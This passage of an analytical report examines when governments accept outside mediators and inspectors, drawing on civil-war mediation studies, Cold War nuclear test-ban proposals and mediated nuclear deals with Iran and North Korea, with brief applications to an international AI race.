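Melin and colleagues found that intense conflicts attract more offers of mediation and more refusals, so even a strong link between deaths and mediation could come entirely from the extra offers, rather than from suffering making the parties more willing. But Branchereau describes a 2009 study by Melin and Isak Svensson in which the parties to civil wars accepted mediation only in the most difficult circumstances, when they couldn't find a solution themselves. *Civil War Mediation and the Conflict Environment* (Reid, Kadera and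 Crescenzi, 2023) also separated offers from acceptance. It found that third parties were less likely to offer mediation when there were other civil wars nearby, but that conditions inside the country did more to determine whether the parties accepted.

Researchers also disagree about how a war's duration affects the chance of mediation. Clayton found that mediation was less likely in longer civil wars, although Clayton and Gleditsch describe earlier work that found the reverse. Clayton thinks the long wars in his data are often small insurgencies that a government can tolerate leaving unresolved. If so, a conflict can last for decades without hurting the stronger side enough to make it want help.

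### Ties to the mediator and fear of interference

Historical ties prompt third parties to offer mediation that the parties to a conflict may not want. According to Branchereau, Greig and Regan measured these ties by whether the third party had once ruled the country as a colony, and found that they made the parties to a civil war less likely to accept. Melin and Svensson found the same in civil wars, but in wars between states they found that a former colony was more likely to accept its old ruler than another mediator. The evidence on wars between states is thinner because it comes from only one of these studies. Colonial history is also a poor guide to how a government would treat an offer from an ally or a major trading partner.

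Some governments object to outside mediators in general. Ari (2022) cites India, Bangladesh and Myanmar as examples of countries that have been wary of mediators in their talks with armed groups, mainly because of sovereignty. A government that is willing to negotiate may therefore still not want a mediator. Branchereau expected former colonies in general to be wary too, because they had experienced foreign control, but she found that warring parties in those countries were more likely to accept mediation.

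Great powers seem to have fewer mediators in their internal disputes. Cunningham, Bauer and Lansdale studied a random sample of 51 self-determination disputes, in which a group seeks more autonomy or its own state, between 1991 and 2015. They looked at periods without armed conflict, when mediation might prevent a war. Mediation was more likely where the group was already using low-level violence or a neighbouring country was at war, and less likely in former French colonies and permanent members of the UN Security Council.

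The permanent members include the United States and China, the governments that matter most in AI, so this is the most relevant finding in the data. But there are only five permanent members, and the study counts mediation, not refusals. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that geopolitics limits what mediators can do, which could mean that mediators don't approach governments powerful enough to ignore them. Outside mediation also threatens a government's sovereignty more directly in a separatist dispute than in talks with another government. The evidence suggests that concern for sovereignty makes some governments refuse mediation, but it doesn't show how common this is.

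### Why mediated conflicts were different from the start

Researchers can't tell whether mediation works simply by comparing conflicts that had a mediator with those that didn't. Both the mediator and the parties had to choose mediation, and their reasons may also affect the result, a problem called selection.

Suppose there are 50 easy conflicts, of which 60 per cent would end in a settlement without help, and 50 hard ones, of which 20 per cent would. A mediator adds 10 percentage points in either kind. If mediators go to 40 of the hard conflicts and 10 of the easy ones, we expect

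40 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7 = 19 settlements in the 50 conflicts with a mediator, and

10 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.6 = 26 settlements in the 50 without one.

Mediation appears to do harm, because the success rate is 38 per cent with a mediator and 52 per cent without, even though mediation helped in both easy and hard conflicts. If mediators instead chose 40 easy conflicts and 10 hard ones, the rates would be 62 per cent with a mediator and 28 per cent without. That gap of 34 percentage points is more than three times the real benefit of mediation.

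Mediators do seem to choose which conflicts they take on. *Democratic Third Parties, Conflict Intensity, and International Mediation* (2021) paired every civil conflict in each year since 1946 with every country that could have mediated it. Only 0.14 per cent of the almost 295,000 pairs led to mediation. Democracies were more likely than other countries to mediate when there were few deaths, but this difference disappeared above about 1,000 battle deaths a year. The paper's explanation is that voters punish leaders for failure, so democratic leaders avoid difficult cases. Democracies' mediators may therefore look more skilful than they are. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a mediator's success is explained by the conflict or by the mediator's own skills, power and strategy (Pospieszna and Schneider, *Dispute or Mediator?*, 2014).

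Statistical models can correct for selection, but only with strong assumptions. The usual method, the Heckman model, estimates which conflicts get mediation and how those conflicts end. To separate the two reliably, it needs a variable that affects whether mediation begins but not how the conflict ends, and Clayton says this is hard to find. He therefore used a method developed by Anne Sartori, which assumes that unmeasured factors push acceptance and settlement in the same direction. For example, a government that is losing its will to fight should be more likely both to accept a mediator and to sign an agreement.

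That assumption is reasonable for a government that is tired of fighting, but not for one that enters mediation to rearm or regroup, as Clayton acknowledges some parties do. This hidden motive makes them more likely to accept mediation but less likely to settle. His check with a Heckman model supported the assumption, though he considers that model unsuitable here.

In a more demanding test, Clayton and Gleditsch fitted a model to civil wars up to 1992 and used it to predict what happened between 1993 and 2003. It predicted fairly well which conflicts would have mediation, but predicted the outcome noticeably less well. They suggest that visible features of a war, such as the rebels' strength, affect the willingness to mediate, while the outcome depends more on private information and on what happens in the talks.

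### From armed conflict to AI

All these results come from armed conflicts or from disputes that might have become armed. Deaths are an imperfect measure of the harm done by delaying an agreement, but both sides and a potential mediator can see them. *Democratic Third Parties* (2021) cites the view that violence may be the only feature of a conflict visible enough to show that the time is right for mediation.

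There is no agreed measure of an AI race's severity, and much of the harm people fear hasn't happened yet. By Bercovitch and Jackson's measure, a race that had killed nobody would count among the mildest disputes, in which direct negotiation was slightly more common than mediation. That classification could be badly misleading if delay allowed a catastrophe later. Bercovitch and Jackson also found that mediation made up 73 per cent of settlement attempts in disputes over intangible matters such as security and ideology, compared with 45 per cent in disputes over tangible ones such as resources. AI involves both, so the choice of measure could change the prediction.

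Direct talks are relatively more common between equally powerful parties, such as the United States and China, but 57.5 per cent of settlement attempts between the most equal parties still involved a mediator. Rough equality is therefore a weak reason to expect either government to refuse mediation.

The reputation argument probably applies less to a dispute between the two governments than to a civil war. Clayton points out that states already recognise each other, so talking gives neither one new legitimacy. A government might still fear looking weak to its allies or to critics at home. A dispute between a government and an AI company looks more like a civil war in that the government may worry that other companies will demand the same concessions. But the company already has legal standing, and it can't inflict the military losses that push some governments into mediation.

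Clayton also found that mediation was more likely if there had been mediation the year before. He thinks a government gives up the most the first time it accepts, because that is when it grants the rebels recognition. If something similar holds for AI, a government that let an outsider do a small job might find it easier to accept a larger one. Some governments may also just be more open to mediators, and would have accepted the larger role anyway. Clayton and Gleditsch could check their predictions against later wars, but nobody can do the same for AI until more offers and responses are on record.

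## Did the United States and the Soviet Union accept outsiders in nuclear arms control?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted outside help with nuclear agreements when it suited them, but they never let a third party check compliance with their treaties on strategic arms (long-range nuclear weapons). The closest parallel to an offer of help with an AI agreement came in October 1985, when the leaders of six countries asked both superpowers to stop testing nuclear weapons for 12 months and offered to help verify the halt. Many of the letters and statements that followed are public, so we can compare the reasons each government gave with what it did, which is rarely possible in the data on wars. By 1985 the two governments had been arguing about outside checks for almost 40 years, and two earlier proposals had failed.

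### The Baruch Plan of 1946

When the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it proposed handing the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry to a new international authority. The idea came from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, written by a panel that the US Secretary of State had convened. According to Larkin's *Nuclear Abolition Scenarios* (2000), the panel didn't believe a formal agreement or an "army of inspectors" could prevent cheating. It wanted the authority to control uranium mining, enrichment and the reactors that make plutonium, so no country would do this work on its own.

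Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented an amended version of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Soviet diplomats wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first and controls afterwards. They also objected to Baruch's demand that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. The talks stalled, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

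The authority would have been an unusual outsider because the United States, one of the rivals, had designed it. The sequence also favoured the United States. As Larkin describes the report, the authority would start with raw materials, and American laboratories and weapons would be transferred later, on a schedule still to be negotiated. The panel reassured Americans that the nuclear plants would stay on US soil during the transition, so the United States could take them back if the plan collapsed.

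The Soviet Union would have had no such fallback. It would have opened its mines and given up its bomb programme in return for a promise that the United States could later break. Even a perfectly neutral staff couldn't have solved this, because it is the same commitment problem.

### The eight-nation memorandum of 1962

By 1962 the superpowers were negotiating a nuclear test ban but still disagreed about who would check compliance. Scientists from East and West had agreed in 1958 on an international network of detection posts. In November 1961 the Soviet Union abandoned that scheme, arguing that each country's own instruments were good enough and that foreign inspectors would spy. On 16 April 1962 the eight non-aligned members of the disarmament conference in Geneva (Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic, as Egypt was then called) offered a compromise.

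Under their joint memorandum, countries would rely mainly on existing national stations and might build new ones. An international scientific commission would study the data and discuss any suspicious event with the country where it happened. The text didn't make clear whether that country then had to admit inspectors or could decide whether to invite them.

The Soviet Union accepted the memorandum three days later as the basis for further talks, but the United States and Britain would call it only one possible basis. The American delegate, Arthur Dean, insisted that a country would have a legal duty to invite inspectors whenever the commission thought it essential. He complained that on the Soviet reading, inspectors could come only with an "engraved invitation" (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Full Verbatim Record of the Eighteenth Meeting*, 1962).

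Dean also acknowledged that the West would have to give something up under the memorandum. Earlier Western drafts let each nuclear side demand an inspection of the other. The memorandum instead let the commission decide when to ask for one, and the commission's members might be mainly scientists from non-aligned countries. This would have given the third party much more power than a messenger or a drafter has.

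In a confidential cable of May 1962, published as the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, the American delegation told Washington that it had "carefully hedged" everything it said about the memorandum. It wanted to seem to be considering the compromise seriously while keeping the existing American position. The delegation feared it would be in trouble if the Soviets produced a draft treaty based on the memorandum. It also reported that the quarrel had deterred the eight countries from explaining what their text meant.

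The memorandum's ambiguity probably helped the eight get a hearing from both sides. But it also let the Soviet Union accept the text without agreeing to admit anyone, and let the United States praise it without accepting it. The eight could have stated what they meant, but they would have risked losing one side's goodwill.

In the summer of 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a treaty among themselves in Moscow. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The eight countries' memorandum had covered all tests, including underground ones, which were the hardest to verify. In a joint statement of April 1962, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Americans and the British had said that instruments often couldn't tell an artificial tremor from a natural one. The 1963 treaty included no scientific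 commission and no inspections. Because it left out the tests that had caused the dispute, the three governments no longer needed the eight countries' solution.

### The Six-Nation Initiative

Underground testing continued for the next two decades. In 1974 the superpowers signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons (the force of 150,000 tons of TNT). The US Senate didn't ratify it. On 6 August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suspended Soviet tests until 1 January and offered to continue the halt if the United States joined.

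The leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania wrote to Gorbachev and President Reagan on 24 October 1985, less than a month before the two men met in Geneva (United Nations, *Letter dated 30 October 1985 from the representatives of Argentina, Greece, India*, 1985). They asked for a 12-month suspension of all nuclear tests, which the superpowers could later extend or make permanent. They believed that the two governments could solve the verification problem themselves, but offered their "good offices", meaning help as go-betweens, if these would be useful. They also proposed to help check compliance by setting up monitoring equipment on their own territories.

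Gorbachev took up the offer in a private letter to Reagan on 5 December. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites*, he suggested that Reagan accept the six leaders' monitoring, and said American inspectors could visit Soviet test sites if doubts remained. The White House welcomed the idea of inspections but refused to stop testing. One official complained that the Soviets hadn't specified what equipment they would tolerate in the six countries, and said monitoring would be good only if it was thorough enough "to do the job".

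Reagan made his own proposal on 14 March 1986, in his *Statement Announcing a United States Proposal on Nuclear Testing Limitations* (1986). He asked the Soviet Union to join bilateral talks on better verification of the threshold treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful explosions. He recommended an American technique called CORRTEX and invited Soviet scientists to examine it and monitor a nuclear test in Nevada that April. He said he would move towards ratifying both treaties if the two sides agreed on a verification system that used CORRTEX. The statement named the six countries, as the New Delhi Group, among those he had corresponded with, but gave them no role in verification.

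CORRTEX measures how fast the shock wave from an explosion spreads through the surrounding rock. The shock crushes a cable buried near the bomb, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. Inspectors need to know the test site in advance and install the equipment there. The method could show whether an announced test exceeded 150 kilotons, but it could not detect a secret test during a ban. Reagan's proposal would have made continued testing easier to check, whereas the six leaders wanted to check that testing had stopped.

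The Soviet government also wanted to negotiate directly. The Los Angeles Times' *New A-Test Proposal Sent to Gorbachev* reports that Gorbachev called for new bilateral talks on a total test ban in a reply to the six leaders. A Soviet minister said the talks could begin in April. Gorbachev was prepared to let the six countries monitor a halt in testing, but he didn't ask them to chair the negotiations.

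The six leaders made a much more detailed offer when they met at Ixtapa, Mexico, in August 1986. *Reunión del Grupo de los Seis* (1986) reproduces their plan, which had several parts:

- Five to eight temporary seismic stations would surround each of three test areas, one in Nevada and two in the Soviet Union. The six countries would help set them up and run them for an initial year.
- Observers from the six countries would work at 20 to 30 existing stations in each superpower, to make sure that the staff used the instruments properly and reported all the data.
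- Experts from the six countries would take part in inspections of unexplained tremors and large chemical explosions, which could look like nuclear tests.

The plan would have put 15 to 24 new stations around the test areas and observers at another 40 to 60 stations. This was far more intrusive than the October 1985 offer, which proposed equipment only on the six countries' own soil. The six also asked to meet American and Soviet experts to discuss the details, and said they would share data on suspected tests and publish annual figures whether or not the superpowers cooperated.

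On 18 August the Soviet Union extended its halt until 1 January 1987. A White House spokesman replied that a moratorium didn't serve the security interests of the United States or its allies. He was answering the Soviet announcement, so his statement is better evidence that Washington rejected the halt than that it objected to observers from the six countries.

### Verification or the wish to keep testing?

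American officials refused to stop testing, saying that verification was inadequate and that the United States needed to test. A government can sincerely hold both views, but an outsider could help only with the verification problem.

US officials repeatedly gave the second reason, that the United States wanted to keep testing. In August 1985, Reagan said the country would join a permanent test ban only after it could match Moscow militarily, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*. In January 1986 his spokesman, Larry Speakes, said, "It is important for us to test," according to a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. Officials said that much of the testing was for lasers powered by hydrogen bombs, part of Reagan's planned missile defence.

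Reagan explained his position most fully in a letter to Senator Bob Dole on 7 March 1986 (Reagan Library, 1986). He wrote that limited testing kept American weapons safe and reliable and allowed the United States to respond to the Soviet build-up. A complete ban was still a long-term goal, but he attached four conditions: deep arms reductions, much better verification, a better balance of conventional forces, and less essential nuclear deterrence. The six countries could have helped with verification but not with the other three conditions.

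The verification concerns were real, though. Reagan's government believed that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit, and it had been trying since 1983 to discuss better measurements. Gorbachev's offer of inspections was also vague. *Nuclear Moratorium*, a Los Angeles Times opinion piece sympathetic to a compromise, noted that the Soviets had tested intensively in 1961 and 1962 after an earlier moratorium. Even a perfectly monitored halt could end that way, with one side ready to resume testing at once and the other unprepared.

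Even so, the Americans seem to have refused a halt mainly because they wanted to keep testing. If verification had been the only obstacle, they would presumably have responded to the offer of stations and inspectors by naming the checks that would make a halt acceptable. Instead, Speakes said that verification shouldn't be linked to a halt at all. The same opinion piece, which treated verification as a serious problem, found "virtually no sympathy" in the American government for a complete test ban.

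Reagan's attitude to disarmament was also mixed. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000, and the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) quotes an adviser recalling that Reagan asked why they should wait that long. But Reagan wanted to keep testing and developing missile defences in the meantime.

So the six leaders' offer is weak evidence of whether Reagan would have accepted outside checks on a promise he wanted to make. The threshold treaty is better evidence, because he was willing to ratify it. For that treaty, he proposed that American and Soviet experts do the measuring. He seems to have preferred bilateral checks, although he may also have thought that the six countries had nothing useful to add to CORRTEX.

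Gorbachev's acceptance warrants the same caution. He had already stopped testing, and American officials suspected that he could do so at little disadvantage because the Soviets had just finished a round of tests. Instruments in Mexico or Sweden would not have required access to Soviet territory. His willingness to admit American inspectors is stronger evidence that he was serious, because they could have exposed Soviet secrets.

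### A private group reaches the test site

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, soon got some of the access that the two governments were still arguing about. On 28 May 1986, it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The Americans had their first instruments running near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, by July. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), a leading Soviet scientist said that the authorities had approved the project to convince sceptics that monitoring inside the Soviet Union could verify a test ban.

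NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes the planned permanent stations, which would have seismometers in holes 300 feet deep. These could detect explosions on the test site as small as a few tons, far below the treaty limit of 150,000 tons. NRDC expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year. It called itself an "honest broker" between the governments and said it was willing to hand the project over to the US government.

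NRDC was not neutral about testing, since it had set up the project to show that verification was no obstacle to a ban. But its results required less trust than a mediator's private assurance would, because scientists from both countries could examine the recordings. The project also challenged the stated American reason for refusing to halt testing. On 8 August the House of Representatives voted to cut off funds for a year for all but the smallest tests, and NRDC credited its project with helping to persuade moderate members. Congressional negotiators dropped the measure shortly before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland in October.

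The US government neither adopted the project nor stopped it. According to NRDC, some officials quietly helped, while Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, criticised it in public. When Soviet seismologists wanted to visit possible station sites around the Nevada test site, the administration would agree only if they also watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX. The Soviets did not accept, saying these seismologists were the wrong delegation. Each government offered access on terms that supported its own testing policy.

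NRDC could still build the American stations without the visit, because it had found suitable places outside the test site. In the Soviet Union it could do nothing without the state's permission, which it received, so it did not get around both governments. The American government lacked either the will or the power to stop it.

Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, but the scientists carried on. That September they set off three large chemical explosions near Semipalatinsk to test how well the stations detected them. *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) describes unreliable monitoring as both a reason for mistrust and a "pretext for delay" in the test-ban talks. Amramina and Pilipenko are Russian geophysicists, and one of their institutes took part in the project, so they may be biased in its favor. The governments then took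 over the measuring. In 1988 they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 they ratified the threshold treaty with new rules for inspections.

| Proposal | What the outsider would do | Who accepted | Who refused | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Control dangerous nuclear work everywhere | United States, which proposed it | Soviet Union | Soviet bomb in 1949 |
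| Eight-nation memorandum, 1962 | Draft a compromise; neutral scientists examine suspicious events | Soviet Union, on its own reading | United States and Britain avoided a commitment | 1963 treaty without underground tests or a commission |
| Six-Nation Initiative, 1985–86 | Help with talks; monitor a halt | Soviet Union | United States refused the halt | Bilateral talks; Soviet tests resumed in 1987 |
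| NRDC project, 1986 | Run seismic stations near test sites | Soviet Union | United States restricted Soviet visits | Official joint measurements in 1988 |

In all four cases, the government that welcomed the outsider already liked the outsider's proposal. The United States had designed the 1946 authority. The Soviet Union thought that the 1962 memorandum required no inspections without its consent, and in the 1985 and 1986 cases it had already stopped testing. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to be wary when a government praises a mediator whose proposal favours its side.

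### Why the superpowers checked each other

The superpowers signed important treaties on strategic arms and verified compliance without outsiders. Under the 1972 agreements, they relied on national technical means, such as satellites, to monitor each other from outside the other's territory. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them, and a joint commission of the two governments handled complaints. This suited the Soviet government, which, as Time noted in 1985, had spent 25 years refusing to let foreigners into its most sensitive military sites.

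Satellites could count missile silos without anyone's permission and without revealing much about the missiles inside. The negotiators chose limits to match, counting launchers, which are large and hard to hide, instead of warheads in storage. (A satellite can also photograph a data centre, but it can't see what the AI chips inside are computing.)

Satellites were less useful once the two sides wanted to eliminate smaller, mobile missiles. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed using both national technical means and on-site inspections to verify disarmament. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspectors from each country to visit the other's bases and watch it destroy missiles, and the 1991 strategic arms treaty extended the practice to long-range weapons.

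By then the Soviet Union had agreed to admit foreign inspectors. One likely reason they were not neutral is that a government believes its own inspectors more readily. In the earlier example of a promise to stop racing, a party kept its word only if a checker would catch it cheating at least two times in three. Suppose neutral inspectors catch 80 per cent of cheating, but the rival government believes their reports only three times in four. It then acts on 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent of violations, which is too few. Its own inspectors would be good enough if they caught only 70 per cent, as long as it always believed them.

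Neutral inspectors would also have learned secrets about nuclear weapons that their own governments might want, while American and Soviet inspectors came from countries that already knew how to build the weapons. Each side could also enforce mutual inspection simply, by refusing inspectors if the other side did.

The superpowers were much more willing to let outsiders inspect other countries than to be inspected themselves. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty brought its members into the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection system, which weaker states such as Iran and North Korea later had to deal with.

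Mutual inspection also becomes awkward when many countries join an agreement. Two countries form one pair, but five form 10 pairs and 180 form 16,110, so a single shared inspectorate is far simpler. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was open to every state, and its text, which Nuke Watch reproduces, sets up an international organisation whose work includes verification. The United States and Russia signed it 34 years after the eight non-aligned countries proposed their scientific commission, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

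## How have mediated nuclear and technical agreements with weaker states fared?

Mediators have often helped a strong state and a weak one reach an agreement, but most of the well-known agreements ended when one side withdrew. Iran has used unusually many mediators. Between 2010 and 2026, at least six governments and the European Union tried to help it reach an understanding with the United States. One of the resulting deals never took effect, and the United States stayed in the most successful one for less than three years.

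### The fuel swap that Washington refused

In 2009 a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes was running short of fuel. France, Russia and the United States offered to supply more if Iran sent 1,200 kg of its low-enriched uranium abroad. Low-enriched uranium cannot be used in a bomb, but a country with enough of it can enrich it further to make one. Iran refused to send the uranium before it received the fuel.

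On 17 May 2010 Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to drop that condition. Iran would send the 1,200 kg to Turkey within a month and receive 120 kg of reactor fuel within a year, according to Iran Watch's *Iran, Turkey, and Brazil Reach Nuclear Fuel Agreement* (2010). Turkey had helped draft the agreement and was also offering to store the uranium. World Nuclear News' *Tripartite agreement on Iran nuclear fuel swap* explains that the uranium would remain Iranian property while in Turkey but be open to monitoring.

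The countries that would supply the fuel hadn't taken part in the talks, but they still had to approve the exchange. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran* reports that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council circulated a draft sanctions resolution the next day, although Iran had indicated that it wouldn't go through with the swap if it faced further sanctions. France, Russia and the United States later sent the International Atomic Energy Agency identical papers setting out their concerns (IAEA 2010). The Security Council adopted the sanctions on 9 June, with Brazil and Turkey voting against.

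Washington had a good technical reason to object to the declaration. Making a bomb takes roughly a tonne of low-enriched uranium, which must then be enriched further. In the autumn of 2009 Iran had between 1,500 and 1,800 kg, and the original swap would have left it with 300 to 600 kg, too little for a bomb. By May 2010 it had about 2,400 kg, so the same swap would have left 1,200 kg, about enough for one. Iran had also begun enriching uranium to 20 per cent in February, which is most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and the declaration didn't require it to stop.

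The sanctions also mattered, because American diplomats had spent months winning Russian and Chinese support for them and might have lost it by pausing. Diehl notes in an account for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that President Obama doubted Iran's good faith and said the United States would keep pursuing sanctions. But Obama had also written to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, in April that a transfer of 1,200 kg would build confidence, so Lula could reasonably think he had delivered what Obama wanted.

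The Wilson Center's *A Reflection on the May 2010 Brazil-Turkey Nuclear Initiative Toward Iran* describes a discussion in which the Turkish scholar Mustafa Kibaroglu called the swap a "unique opportunity" and lamented its rejection. Another speaker, Professor Herz, said Brazil got involved partly because it identified with Iran over technological autonomy. That sympathy probably helped Brazil in Tehran, but gave Washington little reason to rely on Brazil's judgement. Brazil and Turkey got the weaker side, Iran, to agree to terms without making sure that the United States still wanted them.

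### Oman, the European Union and the 2015 deal

When Oman began mediating between the United States and Iran, Sultan Qaboos was already on good terms with both governments, and an Omani envoy had helped free three American hikers whom Iran had imprisoned. American and Iranian officials met secretly in Muscat, Oman's capital, in July 2012. More secret meetings followed in 2013, especially after Hassan Rouhani became Iran's president, and they produced much of the interim nuclear agreement of November 2013.

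Oman was useful as a mediator because the United States and Iran had had no diplomatic relations since 1980, and politicians in both countries would have attacked an open meeting. Oman had no money to add to the deal and no independent knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme.

The European Union had a more public role. Its foreign policy chief coordinated the six powers that negotiated with Iran: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. Under the agreement of July 2015, Iran limited its enrichment and shrank its stockpile in return for relief from sanctions, and the IAEA checked its compliance. The EU official also coordinated the joint commission that heard complaints. Three EU members were parties to the talks, so the EU was hardly a neutral outsider, but it could offer to lift its own sanctions on Iran.

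President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, when the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. The EU wanted to save the agreement but couldn't replace the trade Iran lost, because European companies feared American penalties if they stayed in Iran. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In 2021 and 2022, EU diplomats carried messages between the two governments and wrote a compromise text, but they failed to revive the deal.

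### The mediated talks of 2025 and 2026

Oman mediated again from April 2025, passing messages between delegations in separate rooms. In June, shortly before a planned sixth round, Israel attacked Iran, and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Talks resumed in February 2026, but the United States and Israel attacked Iran together at the end of that month. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, later complained that "those who claim to be in favour of dialogue attacked us three times" during talks, according to Hindustan Times' *JD Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials* (2026).

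Oman could do nothing to stop these attacks, so its mediation gave Iran little protection. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran asked UK national security adviser to help reopen US peace talks* cites an unnamed Iranian source who wanted a mediator "on the same level as America" that could put pressure on Washington. It's hard to see who that would be. Britain, which Iran reportedly approached, is much weaker than the United States and allied to it.

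Pakistan arranged a ceasefire between Iran and the United States in April 2026 and, with Qatar, helped broker the 14-point Islamabad Memorandum, which the two presidents signed on 17 June. The memorandum declared the war over and left the nuclear programme to 60 more days of talks. Geo News' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the wording on the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil. Iran was to arrange safe passage for merchant ships "using its best efforts". Iran read this as American recognition that it could manage the strait, while the United States thought Iran had only promised not to obstruct ships.

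Within three weeks Iran was firing on ships that used a route it hadn't approved, and Washington had revoked a licence for Iranian oil sales. Fighting resumed on 8 July. The 60 days ended on 17 August. By then the parties had broken nearly all 14 points, according to a New York Times analysis cited in The Indian Express' *The Iran-US MoU ends today* (2026).

Iran and the United States were still deadlocked at the beginning of December 2026, mainly over the strait, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). They disagree about the order of steps as well as the terms. Iran wants the American naval blockade lifted and the war ended before it restores normal shipping, and it won't discuss its nuclear proposal until Washington meets its conditions. Arab News' *Iran says Pakistan, Qatar still relaying proposals to US* reports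 that the United States wants the nuclear programme included from the start.

Qatar has drafted an interim deal to get around this, according to *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The United States would lift the blockade and release some frozen Iranian assets, and Iran would admit IAEA inspectors to the bombed nuclear sites. Iran would then reopen the strait under an arrangement with Oman, to which Washington objects, and nuclear talks would follow. At the time of the report, Iran was studying the draft and the White House hadn't responded.

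Having several mediators helps Washington because power in Iran is divided. Qatar usually talks to the speaker of parliament, the foreign minister and the head of the security council, while the United Arab Emirates has a channel to the commander of the Revolutionary Guards. But mediators can contradict each other, so in early December Vice President JD Vance met officials from both countries to make sure they gave Iran the same message.

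Hindustan Times, citing the news site Axios, reports that Washington has repeatedly declined Emirati offers to arrange talks with the Guards since August. Washington was using the Emirates as a messenger at the time, so it seems to have objected to the proposed meeting rather than the mediator.

### What Iran says about the inspectors

Any new nuclear deal would need verification, and the IAEA is the obvious candidate to provide it. The agency had inspectors in Iran for decades, but Iran now says it isn't neutral. In Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, says the agency can't demand access to the attacked sites while unwilling to condemn the attacks on them. He also says Iran has no objection in principle to letting inspectors back into all its facilities, as before the war.

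Iran's main fear is that inspections would help its enemies choose targets. The Iranian news agency ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* reports Tehran's view that the United States can see what inspectors learn and could use it to plan strikes. Iran also says that Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), acts under American and Israeli pressure. According to the Iranian news site Tabnak's *گروسی بار دیگر خواستار بازرسی از تاسیسات هستهای ایران شد*, Tehran thinks its inspection agreement was written for peacetime and that bombed sites need new rules. The state broadcaster Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) reports that Iranian officials called routine inspections "materially impracticable" under attack.

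Grossi replies that without access the agency can't confirm that Iran has kept its nuclear material out of weapons, and the Western governments quote him as saying that no technical obstacle prevents a visit. *‘War of words’ won’t stop Iran nuclear inspections, says IAEA* (South China Morning Post, 2026) quotes him as saying of inspections, "This is going to happen." A treaty also requires Iran to admit inspectors, so it is less free to refuse them than it would be to refuse a mediator.

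In September 2026 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations and referred it to the Security Council. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions (Rahman, 2026, *Iran Accuses IAEA of Political Bias*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution, and China and Russia voted against it.

These Iranian accounts don't prove that inspectors have passed secrets to Washington, and a government hiding a weapons programme would make the same complaints. But even honest inspectors could expose Iran to attack, because they report to a board that includes the United States, and an accurate report of where the uranium is would help anyone planning to bomb it. Disclosure could do enormous harm to a country at war, and choosing more impartial inspectors would not remove that risk. Qatar's draft addresses this by offering Iran more in return for access, though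 apparently not protection from another strike.

### A former president and a great power in North Korea

In June 1994 Jimmy Carter, the former US president, flew to North Korea as a private citizen. North Korea had removed spent fuel containing plutonium from its Yongbyon reactor, and the Clinton administration was seeking sanctions and considering military reinforcements. Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, told Carter that he would freeze the nuclear programme and let the international inspectors stay. Carter announced this on CNN before the White House had agreed to anything, which annoyed US officials. They added stricter conditions, got North Korea's written acceptance, and negotiated the rest directly.

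Carter brought no money and couldn't commit his government. His visit let Kim concede to a respected guest instead of yielding to a threat, and it gave Clinton a reason to put off sanctions. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for two modern reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The United States, South Korea and Japan led the consortium that was to supply the reactors.

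The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years. By 2002 the promised reactors were far behind schedule, and American officials accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its Yongbyon reactor. Carter's mediation had ended long before, and he played only a small part in this failure.

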